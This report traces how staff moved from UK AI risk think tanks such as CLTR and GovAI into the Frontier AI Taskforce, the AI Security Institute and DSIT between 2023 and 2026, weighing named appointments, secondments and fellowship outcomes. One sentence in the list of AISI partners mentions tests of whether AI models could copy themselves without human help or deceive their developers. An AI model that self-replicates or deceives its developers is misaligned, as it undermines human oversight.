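# Moves of policy staff from UK AI risk think tanks into the Frontier AI Taskforce, the AI Security Institute and DSIT, 2023 to 2026

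## The think tanks, the government bodies and the ways people move between them

Since 2023 the British government has been building a staff to study and manage the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced AI systems. Some of these people came from AI risk think tanks, which are non-profit policy or research bodies whose main concerns include large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as its use in making biological weapons or humans losing control of it. The two that come up most often are the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Their government employers were the Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute that succeeded it (now the AI Security Institute, or AISI) and the ministry that set both up, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

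Governments regularly hire from think tanks, but these moves attract more notice than most because the think tanks also advise the officials who do the hiring, often on the same policies, and because the field was tiny when the hiring began.

### CLTR, GovAI and the Cambridge centres

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is a London non-profit that works on AI risk, biological risk and government risk management in general. It says much of its work consists of workshops, briefings and reports for the UK government. Between March and May 2024 it wrote a policy brief for DSIT on how frontier AI developers should govern risk, sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of long-running risks, and gave oral evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into engineering biology. It also met representatives of the Labour Party, then in opposition, to recommend a structure for risk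 management in government.

CLTR's co-founder and chief executive, Angus Mercer, had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, so people have moved from government into think tanks as well as the other way. CLTR was active by June 2021, when *Future Proof* set out how the UK could become more resilient to extreme risks. Ord and Mercer wrote the report with nine others, including Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Haydn Belfield of a Cambridge risk centre and Jade Leung, who later became AISI's chief technology officer. Writing a report together is no evidence that anyone changed jobs, but it does show that some of these people knew each other by 2021.

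GovAI began in 2018 as a programme at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became an independent non-profit in 2021. It researches how governments and companies should handle advanced AI, and it runs fellowships of a few months for newcomers to the field, some of whom were likely to end up in government. Both GovAI and CLTR are funded largely by philanthropic grants, and each had a few dozen staff at most in 2023. For a think tank of that size, losing two or three people to Whitehall is serious, even though they add very little to a ministry's headcount.

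Two related centres at the University of Cambridge have also supplied staff. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) studies threats that could end or cripple civilisation, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies the effects of AI on society more broadly.

GovAI was five years old when AISI opened, and CLTR had been publishing for more than two years. The government drew on these existing organisations, and its demand for staff and advice then helped the field to grow. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) names GovAI as part of an ecosystem that "emerged around" AISI and the 2023 Bletchley summit. That may be fair for some of the companies in the field, but not for GovAI.

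### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

DSIT was created on 7 February 2023, when it took over functions from two older departments, one for business and energy and one for culture and media (DSIT, 2026). In April 2023 ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, and by September it had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce.

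The government hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. That month it also turned the Taskforce into a lasting body, the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) tasked the institute with testing advanced AI systems, carrying out basic safety research, and sharing information among companies, governments, academics and the public. The institute would have no power to regulate and no responsibility for decisions on releasing models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus to security risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. The abbreviation AISI is used for both names.

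AISI stayed inside DSIT until the summer of 2026, when the government of the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised Whitehall. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, assigns AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and DSIT's other functions to other departments. It is hard to tell from outside how far the transfer has got, since AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT at the end of November. For nearly all of the period from 2023 to 2026, people who joined AISI as employees were therefore joining DSIT.

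The AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown a good deal. In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) said AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. In October, HM Treasury announced a further £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The Treasury listed this as a single sum but gave another item in the same package as an amount per year, so the announcement does not show that AISI's annual budget has nearly tripled.

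AISI's leadership has changed quickly. Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was director at the end of 2025 and wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that he had joined only a few months earlier. By 30 November 2026 the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors. Jade Leung gave up the post of chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's undated "About" page, which names Hogarth as chair, still listed Beaumont as interim director and Leung as chief technology officer, so it was out of date on both posts by late 2026.

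In July 2026 Burnham created an AI Taskforce, which has little in common with the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. Its purpose, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, is to direct the government's AI strategy, bring AI into public services and help the economy grow. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it in Cabinet. Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant, is in charge of its officials, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The two taskforces are easy to confuse because AISI is moving into the same central office as the new one, and because Leung, the vice-chair of AISI, is now also the new taskforce's security adviser. A biography that says someone "worked at the AI Taskforce" could mean either body, and only the dates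 will show which.

### Five relationships that look alike

People outside government can work with it on very different terms, which press reports and biographies often confuse. The most useful distinction is who employs the person during the work.

| Relationship | Who employs the person | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Giving advice | The think tank | CLTR staff advise DSIT policy teams on regulating frontier AI. |
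| Partnering under contract | The outside organisation, which does agreed work for or with the government | A testing firm examines a model for AISI, and its testers stay on the firm's payroll. |
| Secondment | The home organisation, which lends the person for a time | A GovAI researcher spends six months in a DSIT team and then goes back. |
| Fixed-term job | The government, until a set date | A CLTR adviser resigns and takes a two-year post at AISI. |
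| Permanent job | The government, with no set end date | The same adviser later wins an open-ended post in DSIT. |

The first example is a real one from CLTR's account of its work in 2024, and the other four are invented to illustrate the terms.

Only people in the last two rows are government employees. An adviser can have a great deal of influence without joining the civil service, so a list of meetings or policy briefs cannot substitute for a list of hires. Secondment is the hardest arrangement to classify. A secondee may sit in the department, use its email and draft its papers while still working for an employer with its own views on what the department should do. Someone on a fixed-term contract has left that employer, though they may hope to return when the contract ends. Permanent officials have the weakest ties to their old organisation, at least on paper. A careless count would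 record an adviser who became a secondee and then an employee as three moves.

Official statements often omit the terms of a move. According to DSIT's annual report, an Expert Exchange Programme and a new "AI sourcing function" helped bring outside experts into the department. The names suggest that the first arranges loans and the second recruits, but that is a guess. The announcement about Leung gives her new titles and mentions that she will also hold a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, but it doesn't specify whether the government roles are ordinary jobs. Verbs such as "joined" or "moved to" reveal little about the terms, so "took a role at" is more accurate when the terms are unknown.

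### Why policy staff need their own count

CLTR and GovAI mostly employ policy staff, who analyse, draft, advise and negotiate. AISI is best known for its technical staff, who build and test AI systems, and nearly every published figure about its size refers to them.

AISI says its technical staff have experience in leading industry, academic and non-profit labs, while its policy, operations and strategy teams come from No. 10, the national security community, start-ups and large companies. The second description does not mention think tanks, but it comes from a short recruiting pitch, so it is weak evidence that no policy staff came from them. The pitch also does not give the size of the policy team, which would be the most useful figure.

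The share of AISI staff who came from the think tanks depends on which staff are counted. In a hypothetical AISI with 100 technical staff and 20 policy staff, five policy staff from the think tanks would make up about 4 per cent of the institute but a quarter of the policy team. A critic and a defender of the hiring could each choose the percentage that suited them. An observer could also overstate the flow of policy people from CLTR and GovAI by including the engineers AISI hires from non-profit testing groups that share some of the think tanks' concerns.

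Policy staff also have influence that does not come from testing models. AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, so its access depends on agreements that somebody has to negotiate and maintain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe how fragile these agreements can be. Citing *Politico*, they write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access returned only after 17 days. Resolving a dispute like that takes policy staff as well as engineers.

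Some jobs combine policy and technical work, such as that of a researcher who designs rules for deciding when a test result is alarming. Some policy staff never worked at AISI, so a search confined to it would miss them. DSIT had its own AI policy teams, including a Central AI Risk Function set up in 2023, and these teams are an obvious destination for someone from CLTR or GovAI.

### What each kind of evidence can miss

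No public register records where civil servants worked before, so the moves have to be pieced together from several kinds of evidence. Government reports and announcements are the most reliable sources for names and dates, but they mostly cover senior people and seldom mention mid-level policy advisers. Think tanks' news and staff biographies cover more junior staff, but only when someone chooses to publish them, and an organisation may remove a former colleague's page a month after they leave. Civil service rules and recruitment figures show the terms on which people could enter, usually without naming anyone.

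Job adverts show which skills a team wanted, though not who got the post, and joint papers like *Future Proof* show a working relationship that may never have led to a job. Personal accounts can add detail, but they come mostly from people who are happy to talk about the move. Journalists and campaigners have found connections that official documents leave out. They look hardest where they expect controversy, so they are unlikely to report an uneventful hire. Ministers' replies to parliamentary questions put the government's position on the record, but a minister can answer a question about a named adviser without revealing how many others there were.

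## Appointments named in government reports and announcements

Ian Hogarth wrote four progress reports between September 2023 and May 2024, the first two as chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce and the last two as chair of AISI. They are the best official record of who joined in the first year. Hogarth named ten recruits in them, none of whom came directly from CLTR or GovAI. Jade Leung had helped to found GovAI, but she joined from OpenAI.

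The reports were also recruitment adverts. Hogarth likened them to the updates that start-ups send their investors, and he invited researchers to apply in every one. In the second, which the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) published on 30 October 2023, he admitted that the government could not match the pay at AI companies and would have to compete on its mission. He therefore had reason to name the people most likely to impress other researchers, and little reason to mention a new policy adviser from a small think tank.

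### The ten people Hogarth named

The table lists the recruits by the date Hogarth first named them. He did not sort people into policy and technical staff, so the last column is a judgement based on his descriptions of their work.

| Person | First named | Came from | Role | Terms | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | September 2023 | A PhD, which he paused | Researcher at DSIT, then the Secretary of State's AI policy adviser | DSIT employee from April 2023 | Both |
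| Yarin Gal | September 2023 | University of Oxford | Research director | Kept his Oxford post | Technical |
| David Krueger | September 2023 | University of Cambridge | Helped to plan the research programme | Not stated; left after about six months | Technical |
| Divya Siddarth | September 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project | Tests of AI's social effects | Secondment | Mostly technical |
| Saffron Huang | September 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project | Tests of AI's social effects | Secondment | Mostly technical |
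| Ollie Ilott | September 2023 | No. 10 | Director | Move within government | Management |
| Jade Leung | October 2023 | OpenAI | None given at first; chief technology officer by May 2024 | Not stated | Both |
| Rumman Chowdhury | October 2023 | Humane Intelligence | Safety infrastructure and social effects | Not stated | Mostly technical |
| Geoffrey Irving | February 2024 | Google DeepMind | Research director | Not stated | Technical |
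| Chris Summerfield | February 2024 | University of Oxford | Research director for social effects | Not stated | Technical |

Rajkumar comes closest to being a policy hire, though he came from a university, not a think tank. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's (2023) first progress report, published on 7 September 2023, Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had paused his PhD that April to join DSIT, and that Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State, had recruited him. Hogarth presented him as the department's only frontier AI researcher. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth again described him as the one AI researcher there when Hogarth arrived, but gave his title as Donelan's AI policy adviser. Whether Rajkumar counts as policy staff therefore depends on which report is used.

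Gal and Krueger also came from universities, and their ties to the Taskforce were looser than "joined" suggests. Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, was to work with the Taskforce while it planned its research before the Bletchley summit. Hogarth gave his affiliation as the university's Computational and Biological Learning lab and did not mention either of the Cambridge risk centres. By the third progress report, Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024), Krueger was returning to academic work and AI safety advocacy.

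The October 2023 report welcomed Chowdhury as someone who would be "working with the Taskforce", described her in the present tense as chief executive of Humane Intelligence, and gave her no government title. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that he had announced her as a research director in October, and that the two sides had now agreed to find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could continue her other projects. He thanked her for her support and advice. It is not clear from these statements whether she ever held a government post, so a careful list would record her only as announced.

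Siddarth and Huang, who co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, are the closest examples in the reports of think tank staff on loan. The Project is a non-profit that develops new ways of governing technology. GovAI also works on governance, but Hogarth described the Project's mission as steering technology towards the collective good rather than preventing catastrophe. Siddarth and Huang were seconded to help develop social evaluations, which test how AI models affect people and society. Hogarth listed their secondments, the two clearest of 2023, under partner organisations rather than recruitment. He did not mention them in his later reports or say when their secondments ended.

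The first report also introduced a seven-member advisory board. Sitting on the board did not make someone a member of the Taskforce's staff. The board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who co-founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control. Three other members were already senior national security officials.

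Hogarth wrote that some of his researchers, whom he did not name, had experience from Microsoft and DeepMind, or from three non-profit organisations that work on making advanced AI safe: the Center for AI Safety, Redwood Research and the Center for Human Compatible AI. These recruits were researchers and engineers, and "experience from" could cover anything from a recent job to an old internship. His list is decent evidence that technical staff moved from AI safety organisations into government early on, but it has no bearing on policy staff.

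### What the published numbers count

Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience. He was making a point about technical skill, so his count of researchers excluded the policy officials working on AI at DSIT at the time.

Hogarth then tracked progress by the research team's total years of experience in frontier AI, which he called his core performance measure. The total rose from 3 years in June to 50 in early September, 150 at the end of October and 168 in January 2024. He didn't define frontier AI research or say whether someone like Gal, who still had a university post, counted in full.

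In February 2024 Hogarth also gave a headcount of 23 technical researchers. If the 168 years of experience belong to the same people, they average about seven years each. At that average, the 150 years in October would imply a team of about 20. By this rough estimate, headcount grew about 20-fold between June and October, while total experience grew 50-fold. Hogarth's preferred measure is more flattering because a single veteran can raise it a lot. Irving alone had eight years in machine learning, more than twice the whole department's total in June.

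These figures barely reflect policy staff. Years spent studying AI regulation at a think tank would presumably not have counted towards the 150-year total, unless Hogarth treated governance research as frontier AI research. He introduced Leung, a governance specialist, in the section on building a research team, but did not say whether the total included her years. By May 2024 the published headcount had reached "over 30 technical researchers", which again leaves out anyone hired to draft or negotiate. The third report included a target of 50 to 60 for the technical team by the end of 2024, but Hogarth set no target for policy staff.

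The 11 partner organisations in October 2023 were ARC Evals, Advai, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, RAND, Redwood Research, Trail of Bits, Apollo Research and OpenMined. Several worked on extreme risks. ARC Evals, for example, assessed whether AI models could copy themselves without human help, and Apollo Research studied whether models might deceive their developers. CLTR and GovAI were not on the list, probably because Hogarth was mostly looking for organisations that could build or run tests. In February 2024 he reported more than 20 partners but named only three of the new ones, so the full list at that point is unknown.

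### Jade Leung's route through OpenAI

Leung is the only person in these announcements who worked at GovAI and later joined AISI's leadership. According to her speaker biography, The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*, she co-founded GovAI at Oxford, completed a doctorate there in AI governance, and was a partner at Apollo Projects, which invested in young technology companies. According to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025), she spent almost three years as GovAI's head of research and partnerships and joined OpenAI in 2021 as an adviser on governance and policy. GovAI was still an Oxford programme when she worked there.

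She became OpenAI's governance lead in June 2022, according to BusinessCloud, and moved to the Taskforce in October 2023. BusinessCloud reported that she joined as chief technology officer, but the official reports suggest she was promoted to that post later. Hogarth gave her no title in October 2023, and in May 2024 he listed her appointment as chief technology officer among the developments since February.

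In August 2025 the government announced the *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025). She would report to Keir Starmer and the Secretary of State, and divide her time between No. 10 and AISI. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that she succeeded Matt Clifford, who had left at the end of July. In September 2026 she gave up both full-time jobs for her present roles as AISI's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser. In the Cabinet Office announcement, AI minister Kanishka Narayan credited her with building AISI, securing an AI deal between Britain and Ukraine, and setting up AI Growth Zones.

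She has worked in both policy and technical roles. At OpenAI she worked on regulation, international governance and safety protocols. As AISI's chief technology officer she ran the technical team and the testing of new models, and as the Prime Minister's adviser she returned to policy. A count of AISI's policy staff by job title in 2024 would leave her out, although she was one of its most influential policy specialists.

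The main official announcements about her do not mention GovAI or any other think tank. Hogarth's October 2023 report introduced her as coming from OpenAI, though it also linked to her Oxford thesis and recommended it to readers. The notices of August 2025 and September 2026 also omit GovAI, and headlines in UKTN and Civil Service World both called her a former OpenAI figure.

Whether Leung's move counts as one from a think tank depends on the purpose of the count. The simplest rule is to record each person's last employer before government. That is easy to check, and ties to the last employer are the most likely to matter when someone starts work. A new recruit will have recent colleagues there, and may hold unvested shares or be thinking of going back. By that rule, Leung was hired from a company, OpenAI, and the hire was sensitive because AISI tests OpenAI's models. Her move was not a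 2023 departure from GovAI to government, because she had left GovAI at least about two years earlier.

The case for counting her is that she worked on much the same problem throughout. She studied AI governance for her doctorate, researched it at GovAI and practised it at OpenAI, so the government was hiring knowledge she had built partly at a think tank. She also kept ties to think tanks after leaving GovAI, or around the time she left, contributing to *Future Proof*, the 2021 report on extreme risks that CLTR's chief executive co-wrote. In a field this small, others have probably gone from a think tank to a company and then into government, and a rule based on the last employer would miss them.

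The broader rule has no obvious limit, since it would also count someone who spent a summer at GovAI as a student and then ten years at a bank. A sensible compromise is to count Leung as an indirect move, separate from the direct ones. Her case is then evidence that someone who had once been at GovAI helped to lead AISI, but not that the government took its staff from GovAI.

### Officials who came up through government

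AISI's directors have mostly come from inside the state. The first, Ollie Ilott, had run the domestic side of the Prime Minister's private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. According to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*, he was a researcher at the Institute for Government before he joined the civil service. That think tank studies how Whitehall works and doesn't specialise in AI, so his time there doesn't make him an example of a move from an AI risk think tank. His successor, Adam Beaumont, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to his official biography, *Adam Beaumont*.

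Nate Burnikell is the clearest example of a career civil servant. According to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*, he began with a government internship for undergraduates and then joined the Fast Stream, the civil service's graduate training scheme. He worked on the government's COVID-19 response, supply chains, and the taskforce that set up the Homes for Ukraine scheme. In 2023 he became head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce. He later served as deputy director of AISI's research unit, where he set research strategy and led the technical teams, and then as chief strategy officer. AISI evidently didn't reserve its technical leadership for trained engineers, since Burnikell, a generalist official, led researchers while Leung, a governance specialist, was chief technology officer.

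In August 2026 UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Burnikell and Henry de Zoete would "join" AISI. For Burnikell this was an internal promotion, as he had been at AISI from the start. UKTN also noted that he had most recently been working with DSIT, AISI's parent department.

De Zoete is harder to classify. As Rishi Sunak's AI adviser, a civil service post, he helped to organise the Bletchley summit and set up AISI. After leaving in July 2024 he became a senior adviser and visiting fellow at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research programme, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Trendall (2026) reported in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* that he returned to DSIT part-time in March 2026 as an adviser on AI and investment and kept the fellowship. In August he became AISI's director.

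A strict last-employer rule could therefore class de Zoete as a recruit from an AI governance research centre, while Leung, who helped to found one, would be a recruit from industry. Neither label would describe them well. De Zoete was returning to government, and had gained most of his experience there and in business, where he had founded companies that helped people save on household bills. His time at Oxford does show that people also move from government into research centres, and that an official can hold a research fellowship and a government job at once.

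Ilott came from No. 10 and Beaumont from the national security community, the two backgrounds listed first for policy staff in the recruiting pitch on the AI Security Institute's *About* page. AISI advertised the non-profit backgrounds of its technical staff, but the sentence on policy staff mentions none, which is slight evidence against a large think tank presence.

### The policy staff nobody named

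AISI did a great deal of policy work in its first year. Before the Bletchley summit, the Taskforce and DSIT's summit team held talks with more than 30 countries at ministerial or senior level. AISI then provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety, which also involved 30 countries, and later made agreements with its American and Canadian counterparts. In *Our First Year*, published on AISI's first anniversary in November 2024, Ilott and Leung described a negotiated text from the Seoul summit and safety commitments from 16 AI companies, but named none of the officials who drafted or negotiated these documents.

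Someone from CLTR or GovAI would be qualified to do this kind of work, but the reports don't show whether any such people did it. In his review of 2025, Beaumont praised AISI's "policy specialists" without saying how many there were or where they had worked. Neither he nor Ilott and Leung listed any new recruits.

Hogarth did not mention Burnikell, the Taskforce's head of safety in 2023, in any of the four early reports, so a policy adviser several grades lower had almost no chance of being named. If five GovAI researchers had taken two-year policy posts at AISI in early 2024, the reports would probably read the same. The lack of junior names in them is therefore hardly evidence that junior staff did not make such moves. GovAI's own account of its secondments is more useful for this group.

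The record is much better for senior posts. Hogarth was keen to announce research directors, and the government publicised each change of director and each of Leung's promotions. It is therefore reasonably safe to conclude that nobody went directly from CLTR or GovAI to one of AISI's top jobs, although someone could have become a deputy director without publicity.

Even less is known about DSIT's other AI policy teams, because Hogarth was reporting on his own organisation. He discussed only one adviser outside it, Rajkumar, and only because Rajkumar had helped to build the Taskforce. Official sources also do not give the terms on which people joined. When de Zoete, a well-known former adviser to a Prime Minister, took a part-time post at DSIT in March 2026, the department announced the appointment itself. But reporters also asked for his hours, salary and grade, and whether the department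 had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Trendall reported that DSIT did not provide the information and said only that the appointment had followed the civil service's recruitment rules.

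## Moves reported by the think tanks and in staff biographies

GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) reports that GovAI lent staff to DSIT in 2023 and that some of its former fellows took full-time jobs at AISI, but it gives no names or numbers. CLTR has advised DSIT extensively, but no named CLTR employee is confirmed to have moved to the Taskforce, AISI or DSIT. Staff biographies from other research centres show two secondments to AISI and a larger number of people who left government for non-profits.

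### GovAI's secondments

GovAI said that in its work with the British government in 2023 it had offered policymakers "extensive advice", written a number of memos, and supported DSIT with "implementation capacity through secondments". The last phrase suggests that the secondees helped DSIT carry out its plans, perhaps by drafting papers or managing projects.

GovAI mentioned the secondments straight after the Bletchley summit and the launch of AISI, so they probably date from the second half of 2023, when DSIT had to organise both at short notice. GovAI used the plural, so at least two people were seconded. Its team had 25 people in May 2024, including operations staff.

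Ben Clifford may have been one of them. He was a Research Scholar at GovAI, a one-year visiting post, and according to his biography in the same report he worked with the government on the summit and on AISI. He was also project manager for the international scientific report on AI safety, for which AISI provided the secretariat. A secondment would be the natural arrangement for that job, but "worked with" could also describe a contract or informal help, so he is not in the table of confirmed moves below.

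The secondments seem to have grown in 2024. GovAI wrote in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) that it had increased the number of staff on part-time or full-time secondment to bodies such as DSIT and the OECD, and that some of its team had also spent time on secondment at AISI. This is the clearest evidence that people worked inside AISI while GovAI still employed them. GovAI reported two people on secondment to the OECD but gave no figures for DSIT or AISI.

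The evidence for 2025 is weaker. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) has almost the same sentence as the previous report about increasing the number of staff on secondment, again with DSIT and the OECD as the examples. The number may have risen two years running, or GovAI may have reused the sentence. A second rise is plausible, since GovAI grew from about 20 full-time staff at the start of 2024 to 40 at the end of 2025. It also moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London in April 2025, which would make a part-time post in Whitehall easier to manage. But GovAI mentioned the AISI secondments in its 2024 account of UK policy work, and the equivalent passage for 2025 covers only research, analysis and events, so it is unclear whether anyone from GovAI was on secondment at AISI in 2025.

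GovAI's explanation for the secondments also changed. In the first report, GovAI described them as help for a department that needed people. In the next two, it also presented them as a way for Research Scholars "to gain direct policy experience", which makes a secondment look more like a career step. A scholar who spends part of a one-year post at DSIT would be a strong candidate for a job there when the post ends. GovAI did not report how many scholars stayed at the department after their secondments.

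GovAI was seconding staff to government before the Taskforce existed. Markus Anderljung, now its director of policy and research, joined the Cabinet Office on secondment in 2022 as a senior AI policy specialist and later returned to GovAI. The annual reports name no other GovAI secondee to the British government.

### Where the fellows went

More people have probably moved into government jobs from GovAI's fellowships than from its permanent research staff. A Seasonal Fellowship lasts three months, and each fellow does a supervised research project, attends seminars and meets people in the field. The table shows how quickly the programme grew and which British government bodies GovAI mentioned each year.

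| Year | Fellows | Applications | Where fellows went in UK government | Where GovAI staff went on secondment in UK government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | Not given | None mentioned | Cabinet Office |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | AISI | DSIT |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | DSIT | DSIT and AISI |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 | AISI | DSIT |

The 2023 entry for AISI may include fellows from earlier years, because GovAI did not say which cohort they belonged to. GovAI's report gives two figures for the size of the 2025 intake, 74 in the introduction by its director, Ben Garfinkel, and 81 in the section on training. The table uses 81 because it fits GovAI's statement that numbers had risen by 125 per cent since 2024.

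None of the reports gives a total for fellows who joined the British government. At least one fellow had joined AISI by spring 2024, at least one from the 2024 cohorts went to DSIT, and at least one from the 2025 cohorts went to AISI. At least one GovAI Research Scholar also moved to AISI in 2025. That makes at least four people, or three if the AISI and DSIT entries for 2023 and 2024 refer to the same person, which is possible because AISI was part of DSIT. The real number is probably higher, because GovAI wrote about fellows and scholars in the plural.

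GovAI found that about 60 per cent of its alumni had settled into longer-term AI governance roles a year after their fellowship. It took on 72 fellows between 2022 and 2024, so about 43 would have settled into such roles, in governments, think tanks and companies in several countries. Of the 20 destinations that GovAI listed for fellows across the three reports, counting repeats, three were British government bodies. If the same share of people went there, about six fellows would have joined British government bodies over three years. The share of destinations is a weak guide to the share of people, because GovAI lists an employer once however many fellows it hired, and the true figure could easily be half or double.

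GovAI described the AISI jobs as "full-time", which could mean either a two-year contract or a permanent post. It did not say whether the fellows did policy or technical work. Policy is more likely because GovAI's programmes are mainly about governance, but AISI employs many researchers whose work involves both.

It is hard to tell how much the fellowship contributed to these careers. In GovAI's 2024 alumni survey, the average respondent estimated that it had brought their career forward by a year and increased their future impact by half, but respondents were guessing what would have happened without it. GovAI also chose its 36 fellows that year from 9,700 applicants, and people who can pass such a selection would have a good chance of a civil service job anyway.

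Counting people by their last employer also works poorly for the fellows. Someone who went straight from a three-month fellowship to AISI would be counted as having moved from GovAI, despite having far weaker ties to it than an employee of five years. For most of these fellows GovAI was a training route, so listing them among think tank staff who joined the government would be misleading.

By early 2026, GovAI had built its first comprehensive database of what its alumni did after their programmes, which it plans to use to improve outreach, selection and career support. If GovAI published a breakdown by employer and year, even without names, it would show how many alumni went to AISI and DSIT.

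### GovAI's core staff went elsewhere

In its report for 2023 and early 2024, GovAI described the departures of three core staff members, none of whom went to the British government. Anne le Roux, who had helped set up GovAI as an independent organisation in 2021, left in early 2023 to become chief of staff to the president of Anthropic. Emma Bluemke, who had built the fellowships up from a cohort of four, also went to Anthropic. Lennart Heim, who studies how governments can govern AI by controlling computing power, left for RAND, an American research organisation, but remained an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

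Le Roux left before ministers had announced the Taskforce, so it was not yet an option for her. But the other senior alumni followed a similar path. By 2024 Allan Dafoe, GovAI's founder, was running frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and Leung had gone to OpenAI before she joined the Taskforce. GovAI called the three departures "notable", so less prominent staff may have gone to Whitehall without being mentioned. On the evidence available, though, the government drew mainly on GovAI's trainees and visiting researchers, while the people who had built the organisation went mostly to AI companies.

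Heim's career also shows how hard it can be to separate trainees from staff. He arrived on a winter fellowship with limited experience, became a Research Scholar and then a staff researcher, and within two years governments were asking for his advice. If he had gone to DSIT, the record could accurately have described him as a fellow, a scholar or a core employee.

### CLTR's advice and its missing hires

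CLTR's news, its account of its work and its staff biographies do not confirm any named move from CLTR into the Taskforce, AISI or DSIT. Each source covers only part of the period, so this is limited evidence that no such moves took place.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) posted six items on its news page between 30 August and 13 December 2023, the period in which the Taskforce became AISI. None announced that anyone had left for government. Two launched reports on biological risk, two were about the Bletchley summit, one responded to the government's resilience plans, and one advertised for a director of strategic partnerships on about £75,000. CLTR's annual reports for 2021 and 2022 came out before ministers announced the Taskforce in April 2023, so they do not cover moves into it.

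Jess Whittlestone is the most obvious person to check for such a move. She was previously deputy director of a University of Cambridge programme on AI shared by the two risk centres. TIME profiled her in 2023 as head of AI policy at CLTR, which it dated to 2020. Two biographies, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Dr Jess Whittlestone* and GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone*, list her Cambridge jobs but no post or secondment in government. Both date from her time as head of AI policy, so they would not show any later move.

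Hamish Hobbs, CLTR's director of AI policy according to GovAI's *Hamish Hobbs*, worked for the British government before he joined CLTR. So did Tommy Shaffer Shane, a senior policy manager at CLTR. A junior adviser who resigned from CLTR in 2024 to join AISI would be much harder to find.

Advice from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) to DSIT is much easier to document. Besides its brief on how AI developers should govern risk, CLTR joined a round table with Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, and one of her ministers before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and commented on the interim version of the international scientific report. In the same period it published an assessment of how AI affects disinformation and sent written evidence on AI in government to a House of Commons committee. The people who did this work were CLTR employees throughout.

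The think tanks also recruited from one another. A GovAI Research Scholar moved to CLTR in 2025, and GovAI lists both Whittlestone and Hobbs as affiliates.

### Cambridge, IAPS and the Ada Lovelace Institute

The best-documented move from a Cambridge risk centre is Shahar Avin's. In May 2024 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced that he would join AISI on secondment to lead a new grants programme with Chris Summerfield, the AISI research director. The grants, which the government had launched at the Seoul summit, were for research on "systemic AI safety", including how to protect people from deepfakes and AI-assisted cyberattacks. AISI ran the programme with UK Research and Innovation and the Alan Turing Institute.

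Avin's job combined policy and technical work. He helped to decide which research the government should fund, which requires knowledge of the science and directly affects the outside field, possibly including universities like his own. The announcement gives no end date for the secondment. The page *Shahar Avin*, from the university's Institute for Technology and Humanity, lists him as an assistant research professor at CSER. This suggests that he returned, although a university can keep someone on its staff page throughout a secondment.

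Haydn Belfield, also of CSER, advised the British, American and Singaporean governments during his six years at the centre, as well as technology companies and international organisations, according to the University of Cambridge's *Haydn Belfield*. The biography lists no government job or secondment, so on current evidence he counts as an adviser rather than someone who moved into government.

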